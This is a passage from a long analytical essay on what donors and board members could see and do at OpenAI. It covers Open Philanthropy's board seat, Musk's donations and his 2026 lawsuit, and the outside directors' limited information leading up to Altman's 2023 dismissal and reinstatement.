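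Karnofsky's seat probably gave him a good view of OpenAI's plans and finances. He was a director while its researchers built GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of the language models that led to ChatGPT, but there seems to be no public account of how early he learned what they could do. It is also unclear how far Open Philanthropy could use what he knew. As its leader, he had the information firsthand, but he owed OpenAI a duty of confidence and could not properly share its secrets with his staff or with the safety researchers they funded. He might have steered grants towards problems he knew were becoming urgent without explaining why, but whether he did is unknown.

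### What the funder says the seat achieved

When Patel asked about the grant, Karnofsky said that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had been important and had brought benefits, but he gave no examples. The published transcript garbles his overall verdict, so readers can't tell whether he considered it one of Open Philanthropy's better grants.

Karnofsky did reject the idea that OpenAI had been bad for the world, calling the question "highly debatable". He guessed that OpenAI cared more about the risks of advanced AI than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. Even if he was right, that doesn't help us judge what the board seat achieved, because OpenAI's founders had talked about the dangers of AI from the start and could have been just as careful without him on the board.

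A fuller account came from the forum, where somebody asked how Open Philanthropy had used its influence on the board. One reply said that Karnofsky "was holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time thinking about them. Some copies of the discussion omit the reply's author, but a mirror of the forum lists it among Moskovitz's comments. The account therefore comes from the man who paid for the board seat, and he had talked to Karnofsky about the grant before replying.

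In practice, "holding space" can mean that a director puts a subject on the agenda, asks what the company would do if a model proved dangerous, and asks again at the next meeting if nobody has an answer. Executives who expect the question may prepare for it. At a young company with few staff and many urgent problems, this could make a difference even if the director never won a vote.

Karnofsky's influence is also nearly impossible to check. Moskovitz wrote that it is "pretty tough in board dynamics generally to clearly establish counterfactual influence". He had some experience of this from sitting on the board of Vicarious, the secretive AI company in which Musk invested. Boards often settle matters by discussion, their minutes are usually private, and a director may persuade a colleague who then believes they would have reached the same view alone. Influence is harder still to establish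 at OpenAI because several of the people Karnofsky needed to persuade already said they agreed with him about the dangers.

So a lack of public examples is not good evidence that the seat achieved nothing. But Moskovitz claims that Karnofsky raised concerns and does not say that OpenAI acted on them, so his account is only weak evidence that the seat achieved much.

### The changes nobody can describe

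Another commenter in the same discussion remembered hearing a member of Open Philanthropy's staff say that the seat had led to positive changes and that the grant did not look like a bad decision in retrospect. The staff member reportedly could not describe the changes because of a non-disclosure agreement. Moskovitz was also unsure what he could legally share.

A director's duty of confidence is a believable reason for the secrecy. But that duty applies whether Karnofsky changed the company a lot or a little, so the secrecy isn't evidence that the changes were large. "Positive changes" could mean a policy that kept a dangerous model off the market or an extra safety briefing once a year.

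The remark should change an outsider's view only a little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose you think it equally likely that the seat did or did not change something important, and that a loyal and honest member of staff would make this remark 80% of the time if it did and 50% of the time if the seat led only to minor improvements. Hearing the remark should then raise your estimate of the chance that the seat changed something important from 50% to about 62%. The increase should be smaller if you allow for the chance that the commenter misremembered, or that the staff member was repeating what somebody else had said.

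Other people could settle the question more easily than Karnofsky can. OpenAI could publish the relevant minutes or permit him to describe one episode. A former director who had no part in the grant could say what Karnofsky changed. When Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined its nonprofit board in September 2026, he asked the world to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). That standard is suitable here, and the public accounts of what Karnofsky's seat changed do not meet it.

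Some supporters of the grant have pointed to results anyway. In July 2023, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023) asked the forum what would have happened if safety-minded funders had not supported the labs. That month, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. One forum user thought this showed that the grant had worked. But Karnofsky had left the board nearly two years earlier, and in May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team in charge of the work. Another user credited the grant with increasing OpenAI's emphasis on alignment, but didn't say what Karnofsky had done to bring this about.

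### Four decisions that he might have influenced

While Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI made at least four major decisions that a director concerned about safety and governance would have wanted to shape. In their comments on the grant, neither he nor Moskovitz says that the board seat affected any of these decisions.

OpenAI's charter is the most promising candidate for what the grant bought. The company published this statement of principles in April 2018, when Karnofsky was one of only four directors. In it, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A company gives up a lot by making such a promise, and one might expect an outside director to press for it. OpenAI also said in the charter that it would probably publish less of its research in future because of safety and security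 concerns.

The timing fits, since OpenAI had said in February that it would set out its principles in the coming months. But OpenAI employed researchers, including Christiano, who were worried about AI and could have proposed these ideas themselves. A draft showing who wrote which clause would be far better evidence than the date.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news, so at first it released only a small version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November.

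In the forum discussion *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI?*, one observer recalls being shocked by the grant, then deciding that a board seat must be worth a lot if it could steer OpenAI in a less destructive direction. When OpenAI held back some of its models, the observer took it as a sign that the company was giving up its "dangerous openness focus", but did not claim that Karnofsky was responsible. The observer had also been reassured by the trusted researchers who had joined the staff. A decision about how to release one model may not have needed a board vote. Holding models back also followed naturally from the charter, so if Karnofsky helped write its passage on publishing, he could have influenced the release of GPT-2 without discussing it.

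Karnofsky had joined the board to help with governance, and his seat mattered most directly in March 2019, when OpenAI changed its own governance by creating a company that could take money from investors. The nonprofit's board would control the company, and the first investors could earn no more than 100 times what they put in. A change this large would ordinarily need the board's approval, so Karnofsky presumably could discuss it and vote on it.

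Sutskever said at the time that OpenAI had reached the limits of what it could raise as a pure nonprofit. That explains why it wanted investors, but not why it capped their returns. Karnofsky may have argued for the cap or for the nonprofit's control. But the founders had their own reason to want both, because they had recruited staff and accepted donations by promising that OpenAI would work for the public's benefit.

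The only effect on this decision that anyone at the funder has suggested is a slight delay caused by the money. Moskovitz thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash sooner, and so would have created the company and looked for investors sooner. If he is right, the grant would have caused this delay even if Karnofsky had never attended a meeting.

The new company made a deal with Microsoft in July 2019. OpenAI said it would license some of its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft, but not AGI itself. A director who feared that one corporation might control AGI would have welcomed this limit. So would any founder who expected AGI to be worth far more than $1 billion and did not want to sell it too early. OpenAI has not published how its directors voted on the deal, so we can't tell whether Karnofsky supported it, improved its terms or opposed it and lost.

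### The attempt to remove Altman

The board may have faced a test in about 2020, when some of the researchers who later founded Anthropic reportedly asked the directors to remove Altman. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a *New York Times* report in which three people familiar with the attempt said it failed and the researchers then gave up and left.

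If that account is right, senior staff brought the board a serious complaint about the chief executive while Karnofsky was a director, and he may have learned of their concerns years before the public did. Through his board seat, Open Philanthropy's leader would then have known about a conflict at the top of the company, which is the kind of information outsiders value most.

It didn't lead to Altman's removal, and we do not know whether Karnofsky wanted it to. The group's leader, Dario Amodei, was the brother of Karnofsky's partner, so Karnofsky may have had to stay out of the decision. Even if he could take part, he would have needed the support of several other directors, two of whom had founded OpenAI with Altman.

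### How the seat lapsed

Karnofsky resigned from the board in the autumn of 2021, though Loeber could not establish the exact date. According to Loeber, Karnofsky cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. He had served for more than four years, about a year longer than the grant payments were due to last.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board on 8 September. Some observers guess that Karnofsky recommended her as his replacement. But she no longer worked for Open Philanthropy, and it would have had no right to learn from her what the board was doing.

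One forum user later argued that the grant had been a reasonable bargain until Open Philanthropy lost its board seat, and was surprised that it had not fought harder to stay on the board of what had become a leading AI company. Others replied that, as they understood it, the arrangement did not bind future boards, and no formal Open Philanthropy seat existed once Karnofsky had left.

At a nonprofit without voting members, the existing directors normally choose the new ones. An outside funder can name a director only if the organisation's rules or a contract give it that right. If Open Philanthropy had held a permanent right of this kind, rather than a seat personal to Karnofsky, it could have kept its representation despite his conflict of interest by replacing him with someone who had no ties to Anthropic.

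Nobody in the forum dispute produced a contract or bylaws, so it did not settle the legal question. Karnofsky's description favours the view that there was no lasting right, since he told Patel that the seat was for "a few years". One forum user also noted that the grant covered only three years, so it was perhaps unsurprising that the seat lasted about as long.

Open Philanthropy could have asked for more in 2017, when $10 million a year still mattered a lot to OpenAI. It might have requested the right to name Karnofsky's successor, or made the last payment conditional on there being one. Altman might have refused, and the request could have soured a friendly relationship. By 2021 the three years of payments were over and Microsoft was supplying far larger sums, so Open Philanthropy had little to bargain with.

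## What did Elon Musk learn about OpenAI as its donor?

Musk stopped funding OpenAI while he still had a seat on its board, during an argument about who should control the lab. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had finished paying OpenAI by the time it lost its seat. The evidence about Musk comes from his lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Jurors read private emails and heard three weeks of testimony, so the public now has a more detailed picture of what Musk knew than of what any other donor to a frontier lab knew. Many of the witnesses had a stake in the outcome, though, and their accounts should be read with some care.

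### What Musk saw as a director

Musk had access to OpenAI as a director as well as a donor. He and Altman were its first co-chairs, and he stayed on the board until 21 February 2018. He gave the lab about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). He also contributed to the rent until September 2020 and gave cars to four employees. In 2023 he tweeted that he had given $100 million, but he later conceded under oath that he had been mistaken.

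Musk knew OpenAI's plans because he helped to make them, and staff showed him systems that the public had not seen. He may not have understood all of those systems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that when an employee demonstrated an early chat program, Musk called it stupid and missed the point, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. Brockman was a defendant and had reason to portray Musk as not understanding the technology.

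Still, Musk's main forecast as an insider turned out to be wrong. Brockman recalled him telling staff in February 2018 that OpenAI had no hope of competing with Google, but OpenAI released ChatGPT less than five years later. Musk said he was leaving to build AGI at Tesla, much as he had backed a rival to DeepMind after owning a small stake in DeepMind. When Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, told him in front of the staff that racing to build AGI was unsafe, Musk called him a jackass.

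As co-chair, Musk could follow the board's formal business, but he also missed some of his colleagues' private dealings and views. In August 2017 Jared Birchall, the head of his family office, told him that Altman had given Brockman a deal worth $10 million, and warned that this would make Brockman more loyal to Altman. Brockman said that he and Altman had shared information when Musk asked, but accepted that Musk had not known about the deal. That same month Brockman wrote in his journal, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon."

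### Stopping the money

The founders saw early on that Musk's money would give him power over them. In November 2015, before OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever worried in a text message that the work would be stressful and hard to stop if Musk was funding it. OpenAI then announced that its donors had committed $1 billion. Brockman says Musk had urged that figure instead of $100 million. But donors can back out of a pledge, and in a motion asking the judge to rule in its favour without a trial, OpenAI (2025) said it received about $133 million in donations from 2016 to 2020.

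By 2017 the founders agreed that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In August and September they spent about six weeks discussing how to raise the money, including through a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority stake and four of the seven board seats. Altman testified that Musk had at first suggested 90% of the shares. Musk told the jury that his stake would have shrunk as new investors came in, as it had at Tesla, but OpenAI says he never guaranteed that he would give up his board majority.

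Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter, but he stopped during this period. OpenAI's lawyer said in court that he stopped in May 2017, while the company's motion refers to August. Perhaps he made his last payment in May and missed the next one in August, but the details are redacted in the public version of the motion. Either way, he had stopped funding OpenAI by the time the founders were negotiating with him, and he was still on its board.

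Despite Musk's pressure, the other founders refused to give him control, and the talks ended in what one participant called a "weird halfway breakup". But the pressure may have helped him get reassurance that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He told the others either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. In September, Altman wrote to him that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Musk heard second-hand that Brockman wanted to keep it.

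Brockman's private notes from two months later were much less reassuring. He wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and added that if they switched to a for-profit form within three months "then it was a lie". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes the note from a ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Musk had extracted a statement of intent but had no way to check it. He presumably saw the note only after he sued.

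Threatening to withhold money also works better than withholding it. Musk had little left to withhold once he had stopped the quarterly payments, and OpenAI had other donors, including Open Philanthropy and Reid Hoffman. Musk's $38 million was less than a third of what OpenAI raised in donations through 2020.

When Musk stopped donating, he may have hastened the change he later sued over. If Moskovitz is right that Open Philanthropy's grant delayed OpenAI's search for investors, losing $20 million a year from Musk would have brought that search forward. The loss probably affected only the timing, since OpenAI's computing costs were outgrowing what any of its donors had offered.

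### Shivon Zilis

Musk still had a well-placed contact at OpenAI after he left the board. Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, had been advising the lab since 2016, at first for ten hours a week without pay. She met Musk there and later worked for him at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink, his brain-implant company. During the 2017 talks she often told Musk and his aide Sam Teller what the other founders were saying, and she was the source of the report about Brockman's wishes.

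In February 2018 Zilis asked Musk whether he would prefer her to "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or to start distancing herself from OpenAI. He chose the first, according to a report on her testimony by Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. OpenAI's lawyer raised this exchange while questioning Musk, alongside emails in which he planned to move some of OpenAI's people to Tesla. Together, the exchange and the emails could suggest that Musk kept a source inside OpenAI as he left its board, while intending to hire its staff.

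The suspicion grows because OpenAI did not initially know that Musk was the father of Zilis's twins, who were conceived by IVF and born in 2021. Zilis and Musk had agreed to keep this confidential. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to publish the story. By then she had been a director for about two years.

Zilis described her role differently. She said that Musk and the founders were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes" and that she carried messages between them, according to Hinchliffe (2026), in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*. Altman invited her to join the board in 2020. Some directors wanted her to leave when they learned about the children, but Brockman testified that he and Altman persuaded them to let her stay. OpenAI's leaders knew that she was close to Musk and had used her to reach him, so it is hard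 to call her a hidden source.

She also testified that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with Musk after she became a director. The "information flowing" message does not contradict that, because she sent it two years before she joined the board and took on a director's duty of confidence. Local News Matters' account of her cross-examination mentions no message in which she passed board business to him.

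In 2023, Zilis voted for OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, in which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained wider rights to OpenAI's technology. Musk says that Altman and Brockman "stole the charity" through that deal. If Zilis was acting for Musk on the board, her vote was odd, unless he didn't object to the deal at the time. She left the board later that year because Musk was starting xAI, a direct competitor.

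Musk may not have needed her to learn the most important news after his departure. In March 2019 Altman sent him the draft press release announcing OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. Other documents at the trial showed that Musk had considered investing in the subsidiary and declined, while saying he was "supportive in spirit". Musk was a former donor with no board seat or contract, and he had advance notice of the change because Altman chose to tell him.

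### Why the verdict depended on what he knew

Musk filed the lawsuit in August 2024. Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman reached the jury. He claimed breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had misused money given for a particular charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that they had unfairly profited at his expense. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

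Musk had a limited time to bring such claims, so what he knew and when became a central issue. The American Bazaar lists the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) explains that to succeed on the first claim, Musk must have learned of the alleged breach after August 2021.

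In its motion, OpenAI quoted a California ruling that the time limit for a fraud claim starts running when someone learns "facts that should raise suspicion and trigger a further investigation". Musk was also suing for fraud at the time. Under a test like that, a donor who hears worrying news and does nothing can lose the right to sue without learning the full story.

Any evidence that Musk had good access supported the argument that he should have sued sooner, so OpenAI wanted to show how much it had told him, and Musk wanted to show how little he had understood. This reversed the usual positions of a lab and an outsider. OpenAI pointed to the draft press release, his emails about a for-profit structure and the end of his direct donations in 2017.

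Musk answered that he had known about changes, but they had not yet amounted to a breach. He told the jury that he did not object to a for-profit company that served the nonprofit, and that he did not consider Microsoft's investments of $1 billion in 2019 and a further $2 billion in 2021 a breach. He said that his suspicions hardened only in late 2022, and that the nonprofit "had been looted" in 2023, when the new Microsoft deal removed the limits on investors' profits. KTVU reports that when asked why he had not sued in 2018, he replied that fearing your car will be stolen is different from having it stolen.

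If jurors had accepted this account, all three claims would have been filed in time. The Daily Journal reports that Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to settle the matter herself before the trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

### What the jury and the judge decided

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI and its founders too late. According to The Decoder (2026), they answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached it, whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly, or whether, as OpenAI argued, Musk had forfeited his claims by trying to hire away its staff.

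Reports differ slightly on why Microsoft won. The Daily Journal writes that the jury found the claim against Microsoft was also filed too late, while Local News Matters writes that the claim failed because it depended on the one against OpenAI.

The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict as the court's own finding the same day and dismissed the claims. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as saying, "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding." Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that a written ruling was to follow.

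Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). There seems to be no public report since then that he has filed an appeal or that a court has ruled on one. The judge hinted that Musk would struggle to win an appeal, because the date on which he knew enough to sue is a question of fact (Fortune, 2026). The advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so an appeal would have to challenge the judge's decision.

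The verdict is therefore decent evidence that Musk knew or should have known a good deal about OpenAI's direction by August 2021. It does not establish that OpenAI made him any promises or that it kept them.

### Gifts with nothing in writing

Musk testified that he donated his $38 million solely because OpenAI had committed to remain a nonprofit. No witness could point to a document showing this. Brockman and Musk's former chief of staff, Teller, both said they had never heard of any condition on the gifts, and Zilis knew of no promise to stay a nonprofit or to avoid creating a for-profit subsidiary.

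The way Musk donated weakened his position further. He gave through YC, which collected donations on OpenAI's behalf, and through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let the donor recommend where the money goes. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction but gives up legal control of the money. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given it nothing himself and could not sue over how it used the money. It added that its tax filings reported no restricted donations, and that Musk had access to those filings and did not object.

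The judge rejected the argument about intermediaries in January 2026 because accepting it would have made many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. She found the evidence of conditions on the gifts unclear but strong enough for a trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that ten months earlier she had called the question of whether the gifts created a trust "a toss-up". The jury never reached that question, so the case did not establish that a donor's unwritten understanding has no legal force. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor quoted by Fortune (2025), took the stricter view that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit company.

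A written agreement would have avoided much of this uncertainty. In its motion, OpenAI describes an earlier California case in which the court allowed a donor to sue. Under that donor's contract with the UCLA Foundation, the gift would revert if the foundation did not meet the contract's terms. Musk could have asked OpenAI for something similar in 2015, when it had few other sources of money. The agreement might have listed what would count as a breach, such as lifting the limits on investors' profits, and required OpenAI to notify him if any of those things happened.

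Such a clause would have made it clearer when Musk had to act, but he would still have had to act in time. If creating the for-profit subsidiary had been a breach, Altman's draft press release would have started the three-year period for suing in March 2019. Musk would have had until about March 2022, more than two years before he sued.

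## How much could OpenAI's outside directors see and do?

After Musk left OpenAI's board, Altman chose to give him advance notice of the company's for-profit plans. A director shouldn't have to rely on such favours. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, so on paper its outside members had far more power than any donor or small investor. But two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, have testified about how little they knew.

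Toner, the policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021, as Karnofsky was leaving. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a director since November 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra. Both voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and both lost their seats when he returned. Musk's lawyers played video of their testimony to the jury in May 2026. Both women had reason to defend their decision, and Musk's side chose which parts of the recordings to offer.

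### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner told a podcast in 2024 (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said the same under oath at a trial two years later, where she testified that she had seen screenshots of the program on Twitter. She wasn't surprised that nobody had told the board, because she was used to that (Robertson, Lopatto and Field 2026).

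Zilis, then a director, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis and Toner both gave evidence for Musk's side, but Toner had told the story before he sued. OpenAI's defenders have tried to explain the silence and have not denied it.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, explained in 2024 that ChatGPT had looked minor. They wrote that OpenAI had released it as a research project, to learn how useful its models were in conversation. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for more than eight months. Many employees didn't notice the launch either. One recalled that colleagues had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

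This is a believable reason for not warning the board. It also suggests that the directors missed little about OpenAI's technology, since outsiders could already use the model. But it means the directors heard only about what the executives considered important, and the executives had badly underestimated the product that made OpenAI famous. People who join a board out of concern about AI are there partly in case the executives make that kind of mistake.

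### Safety reviews and the Startup Fund

Toner's complaints about safety are more serious. She said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes several times, which made it almost impossible for the board to judge whether the processes were working.

One of these processes was the Deployment Safety Board, a group that OpenAI and Microsoft created to review risky models before release. According to Local News Matters, Toner learned after the fact that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the group's approval. She also testified that in November 2023 OpenAI released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a review, and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one. Murati's claim that Altman misreported the lawyers' advice seems to concern the same model.

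It is still not clear whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety review. In October 2025 OpenAI's lawyer asked Ilya Sutskever about this under oath, and he answered that he didn't know (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He also didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, though in 2023 he had thought he did, based only on what someone else had told him. Sutskever was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a director. If he could be unsure whether a major model had gone through its safety review, a part-time director in another city had little chance of finding out alone.

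Toner also said that Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), Altman testified that he had held it temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received any money from it. His testimony answers the suspicion that he was secretly profiting, but not the complaint that he should have told the board.

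McCauley's evidence was more general. She said the directors doubted that the information they received let them make informed decisions, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and said others at the company copied his dishonesty.

Altman rejected this account when he testified on 12 May 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the conflict to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Taylor and Summers wrote that they found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought him back, so they weren't neutral either.

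Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati, who had all worked with Altman as directors or executives, testified that he had misled or deceived colleagues. Sutskever got much of his information from Murati, so the four accounts are not all independent. Still, whether Altman lied or miscommunicated matters more for judging him than for judging what a board seat reveals, because the directors would have been equally uninformed either way.

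OpenAI's outside directors got information fairly reliably when the company needed their approval. When OpenAI considered a large energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested, the two men disclosed their interests and didn't vote. The board also voted on the 2023 deal with Microsoft. But what the directors learned about products, safety reviews and incidents depended on what the executives decided to report.

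### What Toner's criticism nearly cost her

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper on AI safety that mentioned public criticism of OpenAI and described Anthropic's approach more favorably than OpenAI's. Altman asked to speak to her. She testified that he was worried about the paper because the FTC was investigating OpenAI.

Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. McCauley's testimony partly supports this. She said Altman had falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner to go. Sutskever had his own objections to the paper, which he considered "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He testified that at one point he had supported removing Toner or asking her to leave.

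His view is defensible, since a director who publicly praises a competitor can damage the organisation she is supposed to serve. But Toner wasn't revealing secrets, and she still came close to losing her seat. When a nonprofit's directors choose one another, an outsider can stay on the board only while her colleagues tolerate her, and public criticism quickly erodes that tolerance.

### How the directors learned enough to act

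An approach from Sutskever led to the dismissal. Toner testified that he contacted her to share serious concerns about Altman, and that the directors came to see "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. Before then, Sutskever had not talked to her often in 2023, and he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. OpenAI's lawyer probably asked about this to make the directors look remote, but the infrequent contact also helps explain why they hadn't heard the complaints sooner.

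After several conversations, the three independent directors (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) asked Sutskever for evidence. Sutskever thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to those three, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

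Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, then chief technology officer. So the directors got their information mainly from two senior insiders who had decided to complain. The reports that management was required to give the board would not have included this material.

The board seats still mattered. Sutskever took his complaint to the independent directors because they could act on it, and he would have had no reason to send a 52-page memo to a donor. Toner's seat gave him a reason to tell her what was wrong, even though it hadn't let her discover it herself.

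Sutskever also supplied a vote. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but thought it was impossible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023, reducing the board from nine to six. The three independent directors could then tie a vote against Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, but they needed Sutskever's vote for a majority of four.

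By depending so heavily on insiders, the directors risked relying on secondhand claims that nobody had checked. Sutskever's memo repeated Murati's accounts of other executives' experiences, and he had not checked them with those executives because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." The memo named several people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever didn't know whether they had interviewed any of them and couldn't remember discussing it. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

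Murati has now given part of the same account under oath, which makes it more credible. But in November 2023 the directors were about to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive based on a file that came largely from one person, and they apparently had little else to show anyone who doubted them.

### The dismissal and the reversal

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board told Altman in a video call that he was fired. He testified that the directors would say only that he had not been consistently candid. He says he warned them that announcing the firing in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did.

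The strongest pressure to reverse the decision came from the staff. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati, whose screenshots had filled the memo, wanted Altman back too. She testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that within days he signed the letter himself to keep the company from being destroyed.

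Microsoft made employees' threat to quit credible by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted one, so people could stay loyal to Altman without losing their salaries.

Investors wanted Altman back as well, and many employees had money at stake. The dismissal coincided with a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from existing holders, who at a start-up are often employees. A collapse would have made those shares worth much less. It is hard to say how many people signed to protect their money and how many because they admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. Sutskever held a stake too, despite a report at the time that no director did. He testified that he had not been worried about losing it.

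At one meeting, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her reasoning is understandable, since the board's duty was to humanity, and losing the company could be the better outcome if it had become a danger to humanity. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he didn't think OpenAI was in them. The argument was also hard to make to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

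The directors also looked into a merger with Anthropic. According to Sutskever, they held a call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic about combining the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea, and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

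By the following Tuesday Altman was chief executive again. One of his main conditions had been replacing the old board with a "stable" one that "would work with me". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed.

### Why the vote didn't hold

The directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or regulator overruled them. But they could not make 750 employees come to work the next week. The nonprofit's control mattered only if OpenAI still had staff and computers, and Altman and Microsoft could take away both.

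The directors could have prepared better. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Before acting, they could have hired outside lawyers to investigate, asked Altman for written answers and compared those with the documents. The new board later commissioned an investigation from the law firm WilmerHale, which held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. With findings like those, the old board might have persuaded at least the senior staff.

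But an investigation would have been hard to keep from Altman, and Sutskever had kept quiet because he expected Altman to stop the discussions. The directors may also have kept their reasons private in order to protect the executives who had complained. Better preparation would probably have won them more support, but Microsoft would still have had reasons to want Altman back, and the employees would still have had financial ones.

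The dismissal also did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. Toner also denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors. Employees who rebelled over an unexplained dismissal might accept a delay to a model that had visibly failed a safety test, or they might rebel again if the delay cost them enough.

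This immediately left worried outsiders less able to see into OpenAI, because two of the directors who had pressed hardest for information were gone. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month that Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling very advanced AI, left the company. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that the committee's first members included Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Because Altman was the chief executive, a committee that included him was poorly placed to learn about anything he left out. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter,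 a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it.

The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation can also appoint and remove the company's directors.

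The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan and could have challenged it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring, counts 20 concessions they obtained in return for letting the plan proceed. The campaign thinks the most important one is that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

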